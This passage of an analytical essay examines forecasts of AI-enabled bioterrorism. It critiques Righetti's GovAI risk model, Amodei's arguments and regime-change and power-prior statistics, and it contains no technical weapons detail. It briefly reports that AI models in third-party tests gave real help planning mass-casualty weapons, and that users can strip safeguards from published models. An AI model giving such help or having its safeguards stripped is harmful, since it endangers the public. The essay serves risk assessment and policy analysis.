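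*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, responds to this objection by arguing that shortages of equipment and materials are unlikely to last, because laboratories are becoming more automated and companies increasingly do experimental work for others. It adds that some kinds of knowledge help people get past the other obstacles. The point about automation is reasonable, but it makes the date of any break from the historical record depend on progress in laboratories as well as in chatbots. The second point is stronger. If knowledge helps with the other obstacles, a forecaster can't treat skill and access as separate factors and assume that one will still limit attackers when the other no longer does.

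Amodei complains that sceptics keep retreating to new objections. In 2023 they said that chatbots added nothing to what people could find on Google, and later they said that models provided theory but not practical help with the whole process. He thinks most of them underestimate how fast the technology is improving. This is a fair reply to anyone who inferred from the weak models of 2023 that later ones would be harmless. It has less force against the objection about equipment, because a model that gives better answers still doesn't provide a laboratory. Amodei supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, but thinks it should supplement safeguards on AI rather than replace them.

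The case of Aum can support either side. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe Aum as a group with limited expertise and expect that a similar group could do far more harm with AI. Bergen says that Aum recruited some of Japan's best students and had hundreds of millions of dollars, and takes its poor results as a sign of how hard such weapons are to build. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a talented chemist may know little about growing bacteria or planning an attack. Manheim told Transformer that the cult had made its sarin but had not worked out how to release it effectively. An AI adviser might have corrected that, though we can't know whether Aum's leaders would have listened.

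### Whether people would use it

Amodei says the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that people may not carry out a biological attack even if they are able to. It might infect the attacker, it doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and it would take months of patient work that most disturbed individuals could not manage. Bergen gives an example of an attack by other means. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed 49 people with semi-automatic weapons at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016. That was about ten times as many as were killed by Ivins, one of the leading US researchers on biological weapons.

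Terrorists have taken up AI, but so far mainly for methods they already use. Bergen reports that Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of the Islamic State had trained some of them in person. None of these uses involved weapons of mass destruction. The finding suggests that militants adopt new tools worryingly fast. But AI makes bombs easier to build as well as pathogens, and someone choosing between the two will care about which is easier, so terrorists could still prefer explosives even if biological weapons became much easier to make.

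Amodei accepts that the world may get lucky here, but calls this "very flimsy protection". He points out that disturbed people's motives can change for no clear reason, and that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers have shown great patience. He also expects that removing the need for ability would draw in people who have the motive but little skill, as has happened with school shootings. On that view, the intent rate depends partly on how hard the attack looks, and would rise as word spread that it had become easier. The Lucas critique applies again, and here it supports a higher forecast.

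The intent rate is even harder to predict if attackers copy one another. Amodei notes in a footnote that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s, and that mass shootings became more common in the following decades as serial killing declined. He sees no technological cause and thinks murderers were copying one another. If so, people may ignore an available method for years and then take it up quickly after one notorious case. A long quiet period after AI had made attacks easier would then be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

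### Safeguards and defences

A structural break could also lower the rate. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers, programs that detect and block a model's answers about biological weapons, and Amodei says they have generally worked well even against sophisticated attempts to get around them. If such safeguards work, more capable models would not necessarily increase *N*. Better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and earlier outbreak detection would reduce *s*, and AI may speed up the research behind them.

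Amodei gives reasons to doubt that safeguards such as classifiers will be enough. Classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users in some models, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out, and no rule required companies to keep them when he wrote. Bergen cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, in which about a third of 27 AI models gave real help with making or planning a mass-casualty weapon. One company's precautions do little if an attacker can choose another company's model.

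Amodei argues, much as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, that a pathogen spreads by itself, while it takes time to develop a cure or organise a vaccination campaign. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) give the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its discovery.

This is good evidence that a contagious disease can spread faster than the response to it. But attackers had that advantage throughout the period of the record, so whether the risk rises or falls compared with the past depends on how much the advantage changes. Defences can also get worse. Transformer reports that the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of US Department of Health and Human Services staff in 2025, which would weaken the response to any outbreak, whether or not AI was involved. So a forecaster who sets *w* low because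 so much has changed still has to estimate the new rate, and could reasonably put it above or below the old one.

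## The intermediate view: keep the record for intent, replace it for capability

In the product *N* × *p* × *s*, AI most directly affects *N*, the number of people able to attack, and *s*, their chance of success. Its effect on *p*, the share who would try, is less obvious, since people can want to harm others without any help from AI. The intermediate view therefore takes *p* from the historical record and estimates *N* and *s* from present-day evidence.

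Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, has worked this out in the most detail. The model behind his 0.15% a year also gives about 1.0% a year for a world with much more helpful AI systems. It covers only "lone wolves", his term for attackers who don't take orders from a terrorist organisation or a state. The higher figure depends heavily on the intent rate, which he expects to be the hardest factor to estimate.

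### Six factors

The model splits the population into three groups: people with a doctorate in hands-on ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. In each group it counts only people who could afford the equipment. The table gives the central values without future AI.

| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
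|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could also manage everything else | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

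The original's summary tables mislabel the third row. They present the percentages as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation uses them as success rates. About 33,000 biologists could do the laboratory work, and the model counts 22,000 of them, or two thirds, as able to carry out the whole attack. If 67% were caught or stopped, only 11,000 would remain. The value for the other two groups is 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The calculations below use 26%.

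The number of people is the best-measured factor. Righetti started from official American statistics on degrees, allowed for age and wealth, and scaled the result up to the world. The number of deaths is also based on a good deal of data, though from natural epidemics. Most of the average death toll comes from the small chance of an enormous epidemic. When he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages implied by most of his sources fall from 1–4.5 million deaths to 0.4–1.1 million.

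The laboratory success rates are mostly judgement, since he knew of no public study at the time that had measured how well non-experts do such work. The experts he interviewed disagreed widely. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources. He relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and on an estimate of how soon people give up. Of those who put in one month of effort, he expects about a third to continue for three months and 8% for a year. On the survey's median answers, about 85% of the successes among STEM graduates would come from people who kept going for at least six months. Because so few people persist that long, an AI system that helped only them would add little to the total. To make a large difference, it would have to help novices succeed within three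 to six months, before most of them quit.

To estimate the chance of overcoming the remaining practical obstacles, he compared several kinds of crime, including terrorist plots and a set of 23 elaborate heists. Only five of the heists failed, and he treated their success rate as an upper limit. He then raised the rate for novices, reasoning that anyone who had managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable at other tasks too. The 20% chance of an epidemic rests largely on private conversations with experts. It is the rounded product of a 40% chance that a suitable known pathogen exists, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads.

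The record of biological attacks contributes little to the model directly. Its main use is to set the intent rate, though it also helps in estimating the practical obstacles.

### Setting the intent rate

Righetti counts someone as having intent if they would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus for such an attack. He counts such people per million person-years, where a person-year is one person for one year.

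He first looked at people who had sought biological weapons. The START database contains 13 individual cases since 1993 that did not involve a toxin, and at least half of the people whose education he could establish had a degree. That gives roughly six or seven cases among some 21 million STEM graduates over 30 years, or about one per 100 million person-years. Hadshar's two and a half cases since 1970 give about one per 450 million. His count includes some people who would never have wanted an epidemic and misses some plots that never became public. He assumed these errors roughly cancel and settled on two comparable cases in 30 years.

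He converts this into 0.01 per million person-years, which looks too high. Two cases among 20 million graduates over 30 years, or 600 million person-years, is about 0.003 per million. There were fewer graduates in the 1990s, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

As a check, he looked at the rates of other kinds of violence. Commercial pilots have deliberately crashed their aircraft about once per 3 million pilot-years, and the United States has had one mass shooting per 12 million adult person-years. He thinks the wish to start an epidemic must be at least ten times rarer than either. He judged plots to assassinate an American president the closest match. The public list has 32 since the Second World War, which the main text converts to 32 per 400 million person-years, or about 0.1 per million.

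That figure is wrong by a factor of about 32. The appendix has the correct calculation. An average of 175 million American adults over nearly 80 years gives about 14 billion person-years, so 32 plots are about one per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million. The model's 0.03 for STEM graduates, which looks moderate beside the assassination rate in the main text, is more than ten times the correct rate of presidential assassination plots.

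Two other methods produced very wide ranges. One multiplied the number of people whose beliefs might justify an epidemic by the share of extremists who act on their beliefs. Righetti treats the result as a lower bound because many attackers have no ideology. The other was the survey, where some answers were so high that he suspected people had misread the question. In the appendix, he combines his methods and gets a rate of one per billion person-years, or 0.001 per million, while the model uses a rate thirty times higher.

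The rate should arguably be set higher than the public record suggests. Police may never announce a plot they have stopped, and for one toxin some experts told him that the true American rate was more than thirty times the public count. But if 0.03 per million a year applied to all 20 million STEM graduates, one of them would start such a project about every 20 months. That would be 18 attempts over 30 years, compared with the two he infers from history. Perhaps the other 16 people gave up early and told nobody. The record can't rule that out, but a forecaster who assumes it is basing the rate on a guess about what the record misses rather than on the record itself.

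Two cases would be a weak basis for estimating a rate even if everyone agreed on them. If the true average were 7 per 30 years, two or fewer would still occur in about 3% of such periods, and if it were 0.25, two or more would occur about as often. Two cases are therefore compatible with averages that differ by a factor of nearly thirty. The cases are also a poor match for lone attackers. Hadshar's one strong candidate, Aum, was too large to be a lone wolf in Righetti's sense, and her six doubtful candidates are also groups, including al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. So the intent rate for lone attackers rests partly on judgements about what organisations would have done with a technology they didn't have.

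He acknowledges the uncertainty by giving a hundredfold range for STEM graduates, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. The appendix's figure of one in a billion, or 0.001 per million, is below that range.

### Eleven times the people, seven times the risk

In the AI scenario, a hypothetical randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to complete a laboratory task about as hard as making an influenza virus within three months, and a panel of security experts judges AI-assisted attack plans to be satisfactory. Righetti then raises laboratory success from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 20% to 40% for biologists and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The number of people able to attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%).

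These results come from 100,000 simulated runs, each of which draws a value for every factor from its range. Multiplying the central values won't reproduce them exactly. For instance, 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750 a year, but the model reports 2,000, because the 2.5 million is a mean that a few huge epidemics pull upward and the 2,000 is a median. The central values do come close enough to show where the risk comes from:

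| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People able to attack, today | 20,000 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 124,000 |
| Attacks per 1,000 years, today | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| People able to attack, with AI | 40,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1.13 million |
| Attacks per 1,000 years, with AI | 12.1 | 34.3 | 10.4 | 56.8 |

One attack in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. The risk grows more slowly than the number of people able to attack because nearly all those who gain the ability from AI belong to groups with lower intent rates. Biologists with doctorates are a sixth of the people able to attack today but account for about three quarters of the risk. With AI, their share of the risk falls to about a fifth.

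The increase would be smaller still if Righetti had kept the intent rates fixed. He doubles them for STEM graduates and for everyone else, reasoning that more people will try once they know it has become easier. Without the doubling, the central values give 0.69% a year, about four times today's figure. So about 40% of the model's final risk comes from assuming that intent will change, even though the model is the fullest version of the idea that a forecaster can keep the record for intent.

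By contrast, he leaves the rate of practical success unchanged, even though the scenario includes AI help with planning. He reasons that the newcomers would be less capable on average than the people who can do the laboratory work today, and that AI's help would roughly make up for this. In a further scenario, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous pathogens. The chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000.

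Suppose the appendix is right and the intent rate among non-biologists is one in a billion, doubling to two in a billion with AI. Today's estimated risk hardly changes, at 0.12% a year, because most of it comes from biologists. But the estimate with AI falls from 1.1% to 0.28% a year. The intent rate among non-biologists, which is the least certain number in the model, therefore affects the forecast with AI much more than the estimate of today's risk.

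### What the reviewers thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025 and gave their own values. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic was 0.1% without future AI (90% range 0.01% to 1%) and 0.6% with it (0.1% to 3.3%). Righetti's summary on the GovAI website presents these medians as the headline result, but his own figures in the full report are 0.15% and 1.0%.

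The six experts expected AI to help fewer people than he expected. Their median estimate of the number of people able to attack rose from 75,000 to 350,000, a little under fivefold, and their median estimate of the risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. The superforecasters estimated somewhat higher rates of intent than he did.

The reviewers' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because all eleven had read a draft with his numbers and reasons before they answered, and people who have just seen an estimate tend to stay near it. He says he accepted some anchoring in exchange for better-informed answers. The medians also hide disagreement, since in several cases one reviewer's 90% range did not overlap with another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey offers a more independent check because its participants had not seen his figures. Its baseline of 0.3% a year is twice his, but it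 also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by governments.

### Whether the evidence can support a number

Anterola and colleagues, who in July 2026 judged the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold, use a similar calculation. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm from each success. They do this once with AI and once without, and take the difference as the harm that AI adds.

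For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues could start from an estimate of current worldwide damage, about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other numbers in their cyber model are their own illustrative guesses, so the advantage over biology is limited. Still, a forecaster who knows the total to within a factor of ten can notice when the guesses add up to something implausible. For biology, Righetti's range for expected deaths without future AI runs from 146 to 35,000 a year, a factor of 240, and there is no observed total to compare it with. Anterola and colleagues use their framework for biology only to identify missing evidence.

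Righetti's range is so wide that a company could cite his calculation to call an AI system acceptable, and a regulator could cite it to call the same system dangerous. His model can still help a forecaster by showing, for example, that someone who doubts the 1.0% should focus on the intent of STEM graduates much more than on their number.

Unlike Righetti, Anterola and colleagues also account for how a company releases its AI model. They multiply the harm by a factor that equals 1 when anyone can use the model through the company's own service. The factor is lower when the company restricts access and can be higher when the company publishes the model itself, because users can then remove the safeguards. Righetti's 1.0% is the yearly risk before any safeguards. If safeguards and restricted access prevented nine tenths of the added risk, the yearly risk would be about 0.24%. A forecaster who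 quotes the 1.0% as a prediction assumes that would-be attackers can get unrestricted help.

### Whether intent stays put when ability grows

The approach requires *p* to keep roughly its old value while *N* rises. This is hard to sustain under Righetti's definition of intent, which covers what people do as well as what they wish for. He points out that someone who expects to need a year for a 1% chance of success is less likely to try than someone who expects a 20% chance after three months. This is one of his reasons for giving biologists an intent rate ten times that of STEM graduates. Another is that biologists are more aware that such an attack is possible.

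But in the AI scenario, STEM graduates have an 11% chance of success in the laboratory, more than half the chance biologists have today. If the prospect of success makes biologists more likely to try, the graduates' intent rate should rise much closer to theirs, and it is hard to see why it would only double. If it rose to 0.3 per million, the yearly chance of an epidemic would be about 3.9%. That estimate is probably too high, since training also makes biologists more aware of the option, but a forecaster cannot use the record to choose a rate between 0.03 and 0.3.

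Amodei expects the opposite, that people with scientific training have less motive than others because they have more to lose. Both positions could be right, since biologists may be less likely to want mass death, while those who do want it may be far more likely to think of using a virus. But the forecast depends heavily on which assumption it uses. If biologists had the same intent rate as STEM graduates, today's risk would be only 0.05% a year, and AI would raise it about seventeenfold, to 0.9%.

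Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers make catastrophic terrorism worse as AI improves. They break the expected harm into attempt rate, success rate and severity, and judge separately whether each is likely to rise, rather than holding the attempt rate fixed. On their scale, "likely" means a probability of about 55% to 75%, and a "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%.

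| What changes | More attempts? | More success? | Greater severity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters carry skills out of war zones | Unlikely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps people plan attacks | Likely | Likely | Realistic possibility |
| AI helps groups work together | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility |

These judgements cover terrorism of every kind and give only the direction of change. A "likely" rise in attempts could be 5% or fivefold, so a forecaster can't use the table as an input to Righetti's model. The judgements also assume that attackers can get capable AI systems. Kempkey and colleagues also use different terms from Righetti. They expect more attempts partly because AI enlarges the pool of capable people, which Righetti has already counted in the number able to attack. A forecaster who took his elevenfold rise in able people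 and then raised the intent rate because of their table would count some of the same people twice.

Drone attacks by Mexican cartels are an example of how quickly attempts can follow ability. The cartels carried out 5 in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023 alone. They had already been extremely violent for years, so the increase is more plausibly explained by a new method becoming practical than by a sudden growth in the wish to kill. An analyst in 2020 who had estimated the cartels' "intent to use drones" from their past attacks would have been wrong by a factor of nearly fifty within two years. However, drones suit a cartel's purposes much better than an epidemic would, because the operator can choose the target.

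There is some evidence that intent to use disease as a weapon is more stable. Righetti cites research finding that COVID-19, which showed what a pandemic can do, did not seem to make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of al-Qaeda or the Islamic State. Both had earlier steered their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which are less likely than a contagious disease to kill their own supporters. This is a good reason to expect restraint from organisations with a community to protect, but the model is about lone attackers, who may have no such community.

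Organisations also influence people who never join them. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and attackers with no connection to any group carried out about half of them. The intent rate can therefore triple within a few years without any change in technology, so a 30-year average is a doubtful guide to any particular year.

The record provides the least evidence about the people who matter most to the forecast, those who could carry out an attack. If 89,000 people had been able to do so for the past 30 years, the absence of any known attempt among them would, by the rule of three, rule out only intent rates above roughly 1.1 per million people per year. The average rate in Righetti's model is about a tenth of that or less. To justify his lower figure from the record, a forecaster has to assume that people who wanted a virus but couldn't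 make one would have revealed this through some other plot, and that people who gain the ability from AI will want one no more often than people without the ability did.

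## Models that mix an unchanged and a changed world

Righetti's two estimates are 0.15% a year without future AI systems and about 1.0% with them. A forecaster who has to give a single number for next year doesn't know which estimate will apply, but can average the two, weighting each by the probability that it does. This is a regime-change model. In statistics, a regime is a period in which one process governs the rate of events. Forecasters can use the model to see which disagreements about AI matter most to the forecast and how quickly later events could resolve them, though it can't settle who is right.

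### Averaging the two rates

Let λ0 be the yearly rate of epidemics if the world is unchanged, and λ1 the rate if it has changed. With *w* again standing for the probability of "unchanged", the forecast is

*w*λ0 + (1 − *w*)λ1

Suppose λ0 is 0.15% and λ1 is 1.05%, seven times as much, which is close to Righetti's results for lone attackers. If *w* is 0.8, the forecast is 0.8 × 0.15% + 0.2 × 1.05%, or 0.33% a year. Nearly two thirds of that comes from the changed world, even though it has only a 20% chance of being the real one. If λ1 were 10% instead, the forecast would be 2.1%, and almost all of it would come from the changed world.

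| Probability that the world is unchanged (*w*) | λ1 = 0.45% | λ1 = 1.05% | λ1 = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.17% | 0.20% | 0.64% |
| 0.8 | 0.21% | 0.33% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.39% | 0.87% | 8.0% |

The lowest value of λ1 is the earlier case in which AI only triples an attacker's chance of success. Two people who both set *w* at 0.8 can publish forecasts ten times apart, 0.21% and 2.1%, because they disagree about how bad the changed world would be. By contrast, if they agree that λ1 is 1.05%, moving *w* from 0.95 to 0.2 raises the forecast by a factor of about four and a half. Someone who is 95% sure that nothing has changed, but expects an epidemic every ten years if it has, ends up with a slightly higher forecast than someone who is undecided and expects a milder change. People who argue about whether AI has "changed everything" can therefore miss their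 larger disagreement, which is about how bad the changed world would be.

It is easy to go wrong when extending the average over many years. The chance of *T* years without an epidemic is

*w* · e^(−λ0*T*) + (1 − *w*) · e^(−λ1*T*)

With *w* at 0.8 and λ1 at 10%, this gives a 26% chance of at least one epidemic in fifty years. Applying the average rate of 2.1% to each year separately gives 65%, which is wrong because it treats every year as a new draw between the two worlds, when a single draw covers all fifty years. If the world is unchanged, which is 80% likely, the chance of an epidemic over fifty years at 0.15% a year is only 7%.

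The 0.33% forecast also leaves out the uncertainty in both rates. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario reaches 13% a year, which implies a 5% chance that the rate is even higher. That chance alone adds at least 0.65 percentage points to the average rate in that scenario. If the uncertainty in each rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for such quantities, his ranges imply a combined forecast of between 0.8% and 1.0% a year, around three times the original 0.33%.

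### One weight for ability and another for intent

The intermediate view needs two weights, and the central values in Righetti's model give a yearly chance of an epidemic for each combination:

| | Intent unchanged | Intent doubled outside biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ability unchanged | 0.16% | 0.20% |
| Ability increased by AI | 0.69% | 1.1% |

Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that ability is unchanged and an 80% chance that intent is unchanged. If the two are independent, the forecast is 0.60% a year. If intent rises only in worlds where ability has risen, the forecast is 0.62%, so a link between the two barely changes the forecast here.

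The size of the possible rise in intent matters far more. If STEM graduates became as likely to try as biologists, the bottom right figure would be the 3.9% calculated earlier, and the independent forecast would be 1.0%. So even if someone is 80% confident that the historical intent rate still holds, their forecast depends heavily on a guess about how much intent would rise in the remaining 20% of cases.

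### What quiet years and epidemics do to the weight

Once a forecaster has chosen both rates and a starting weight, later events determine how the weight should move. The chance of *T* quiet years is e^(−λ0*T*) in the unchanged world and e^(−λ1*T*) in the changed one. Dividing the second by the first gives

e^(−(λ1 − λ0)*T*)

This is a Bayes factor, the number of times more probable some evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. The forecaster multiplies the odds that the world has changed by this factor. A 20% probability means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. At the illustrative rates, ten quiet years give a Bayes factor of about 0.91, which lowers the odds to 0.228 and the probability to 18.6%. The forecast falls from 0.33% to 0.32%. It would take about 77 quiet years to halve the odds.

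An epidemic is far more informative. In any short period its probability is proportional to the rate, so it is seven times as probable in the changed world. One epidemic raises the odds of a changed world from 0.25 to 1.75, a probability of about 64%. The forecast more than doubles, to 0.72% a year.

| | λ1 = 1.05% | λ1 = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "changed" at the start | 20% | 20% |
| After ten quiet years | 18.6% | 8.5% |
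| Quiet years needed to halve the odds | 77 | 7 |
| After one epidemic | 64% | 94% |

Predictions of extreme danger are much easier to test than predictions of moderate danger. A decade without an epidemic should considerably weaken someone's confidence in a 10% yearly risk. But someone who expects a yearly risk of 1.05%, seven times the old risk, could live a full life without an epidemic and still have little reason to reconsider.

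Only quiet years after the possible change can shift the weight on the changed world. Someone who thinks AI has changed the world agrees that the old rate applied in the 1980s, so the absence of an epidemic then is equally probable on both views and has a Bayes factor of exactly 1. The record from before the possible change helps to estimate λ0, but however long it is, it can't show whether λ0 still applies. If the change came with ChatGPT in November 2022, the nearly four quiet years since then would have lowered a 20% probability of a changed world to 19.4%.

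### Giving old data partial credit

The mixture treats the old rate as either still correct or replaced. A forecaster might instead think that the past only partly resembles the present, so the old data should get partial weight. Medical statisticians face this problem when they run a new trial and have results from an earlier one with somewhat different patients. In *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, Ibrahim and Chen (2000) proposed a solution that has become standard.

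The likelihood of a rate is the probability of the observed data at that rate. Ibrahim and Chen raise the likelihood from the old data to a power, *a*0, between 0 and 1, and use the result, called a power prior, as the starting point for analysing the new data. The old data count in full when *a*0 is 1 and not at all when it is 0.

The likelihood of fifty years without events is e^(−50λ). Raising it to the power *a*0 = 0.2 gives e^(−10λ), which is exactly the likelihood of ten years without events, so the fifty years count as ten. *From priors to performance* (2026) gives the same rule as an approximation for data in general, stating that old data count as *a*0 times their actual number.

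Using the Jeffreys prior as before, this discount raises the estimated rate from 1% to 5% a year. The method is awkward to apply to a record with no events. Discounting old data in a drug trial can move the estimate up or down. Discounting such an empty record always raises the estimate, even if nobody has found evidence that the danger grew, because the event-free years are all that keep it low.

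The effect is much smaller for someone who has other information. Suppose a forecaster starts with a guess of 0.3% a year and is about as confident in it as if they had seen half an event in 167 years. Counting ten empty years lowers the guess to 0.28%, and counting all fifty lowers it to 0.23%. People with a detailed model of attackers' abilities and motives don't need to agree on how much weight to give the empty years.

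When the result depends more on the old data, the choice of *a*0 can decide the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen show this with two trials of AZT, an early HIV drug. The new trial had 183 participants with hereditary clotting disorders, and the old one had 823 participants. In an analysis that ended up giving the old trial about 2% of full weight, the drug could plausibly have had no effect or even been harmful. The 95% interval excluded zero only when the weight rose to about half. Ibrahim and Chen advise analysts to try several weights, some small and some large, and check whether the conclusion changes.

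These models also give a reason to keep the old data. If 4 of 50 animals exposed to a chemical develop a tumour and none of 50 unexposed animals do, the difference isn't statistically significant. But the same four cases can be significant if that tumour has hardly ever appeared in unexposed animals in earlier studies. Similarly, after a first bioterrorist epidemic, a long record without any would make coincidence a less plausible explanation.

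Extending the record further back has limited value. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a maximum for the amount of old data worth counting. This maximum depends on how different the old and new processes are, and a longer record can't raise it. Applied crudely to epidemics, the formula gives a maximum of several decades if the annual rate rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most years have no epidemic at either rate and the old years still resemble the new ones. If the rate rises to 10%, the maximum is about five years or less, whether the record covers fifty years or five hundred. The formula suits larger data sets than this one, so these figures are only a rough guide.

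Statisticians can also estimate *a*0 from the data rather than choosing it. *ANPP* (2024) reports that, with enough data, any discrepancy between old and new results drives the estimate to zero. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) argues that even full agreement does not drive it to 1. This matters little for epidemics, because four years without one are too few to show either agreement or conflict with the previous fifty.

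### Letting new data decide

*Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues, 2014) develops a method closer to the two-world model. It combines a prior based on past trials with a vague prior that allows a wide range of results. The analyst gives each prior a starting weight, and the new data change the weights through a Bayes factor. Statisticians call the combination a robust mixture prior because it keeps old data from distorting the answer when they conflict with the new data.

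In an invented example, 20 of 100 untreated patients recovered in an earlier trial, and researchers running a new one think there is an 80% chance that its untreated patients are similar. If 4 of the first 20 recover, the probability that the old data apply rises to 94%. If 12 of 20 recover, it drops to 3% and the old trial has almost no influence on the final estimate, so the researchers don't have to decide for themselves whether to discard it.

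For a single earlier study, *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* defines the weight on the vague part, 1 − *w* in our notation, as the prior probability that the new group differs systematically from the old one. Schmidli's approach also works for counts of rare events, and Weber, Li and colleagues describe software for this in *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Tools*.

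But a vague alternative poorly represents what people who worry about AI believe. If the vague part carries as much information as half an epidemic in one year, it implies an average of one epidemic every two years, which nobody in this debate has proposed. Ten years without an epidemic would then raise *w* from 80% to 92%. If the alternative were instead the specific claim that the rate is now 1.05%, the same ten years would raise *w* only to 81.4%. An analyst who used the vague version could report that the data had vindicated the historical record, when the data had only counted against a view that no one held. For epidemics, the model of the changed world should use a definite rate, or a range of rates that somebody is prepared to defend.

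Statisticians running drug trials can also set the starting weight in a way that forecasters cannot. The weight in principle expresses a belief about which prior is right, but *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* explains that statisticians often choose it to keep errors, such as declaring that a useless drug works, acceptably rare. They can simulate a trial thousands of times under different weights and count the mistakes. A forecaster could simulate epidemics too, but would have to invent the rates, so the simulations would not show whether 0.8 is a better starting weight than 0.5.

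### Regime switching and tests for a break

Economists usually have much more data. In 1989 James Hamilton published a model in which the American economy switches between two hidden states, roughly expansion and recession. Each state has its own average growth rate and chance of continuing into the next quarter. Hamilton used more than thirty years of quarterly output figures to estimate these values and the probability that the economy had been in recession in any particular quarter. His recession dates closely matched the official ones.

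Unlike the simple mixture, Hamilton's approach allows the world to switch back. That would be useful here, since better safeguards could undo a rise in risk. But Hamilton could compare the two states because his data covered several recessions. The record of bioterrorism contains no epidemics, so it can't be used to estimate λ1 or the chance of a switch, and a forecaster would have to supply both.

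Tests for a structural break fail for much the same reason. They measure whether events before and after some date differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose there were fifty years without an epidemic before the possible break and ten years of data after it. If the rate never changed, any one epidemic would have a 1 in 6 chance of falling in the last ten years, so a single epidemic there would not be significant at the usual 5% level. Two would be significant, because the chance of both falling in those years is 1 in 36. But even if the rate had risen sevenfold, to 1.05% a year, the chance of two or more epidemics in ten years would be only about 0.5%, so the test would almost always miss the increase.

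A single epidemic can move the two-world model from 20% to 64% because the forecaster has already assumed a rate for each world. The result is no more reliable than those two rates. Plots and small attacks happen more often than epidemics, so a change in their frequency might be detectable sooner, but a rise in crude attacks would not necessarily mean a rise in epidemics.

### Clancy's "time of perils"

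The fullest published model of this type, in Clancy's (2024) *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, was designed to answer a different question: whether faster science is good for the world if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer dangerous viruses. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, calls the period after that day the "time of perils". His model has a constant baseline rate of engineered pandemics, *q*0, until a certain year, when the rate jumps to a higher value, *q*1.

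He estimated the rates from the XPT, a 2022 tournament in which participants forecast the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by each of three dates.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Chance by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| Chance by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Yearly rate before the jump (*q*0) | 0.04% | 0.18% |
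| Yearly rate after the jump (*q*1) | 0.08% | 0.53% |
| Year of the jump | 2038 | 2037 |

Only the first three rows come from the tournament, and Clancy derived the rest in three steps. He first adjusted for the possibility that humanity would go extinct for some other reason or that AI would transform society, assuming that no engineered pandemic could happen after either event. This assumption sets λ1 to zero in the mixture formula. Dividing each forecast by the chance that neither event has happened gives the risk in a world still like the present one. The adjustment barely changes the superforecasters' forecasts, but the experts saw a 30% chance of one of these events by 2100, so their forecast for that date rises from 10.25% to 14.6%.

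For the baseline, Clancy spread the adjusted forecast for 2030 evenly over the seven years from 2023. For the experts, this turned 1.26% into 0.18% a year. That rate was too low to reach their forecast for 2050, so he solved for the later rate that would make up the difference. His formula gives 0.53%, which matches his text, but his table lists 0.58%.

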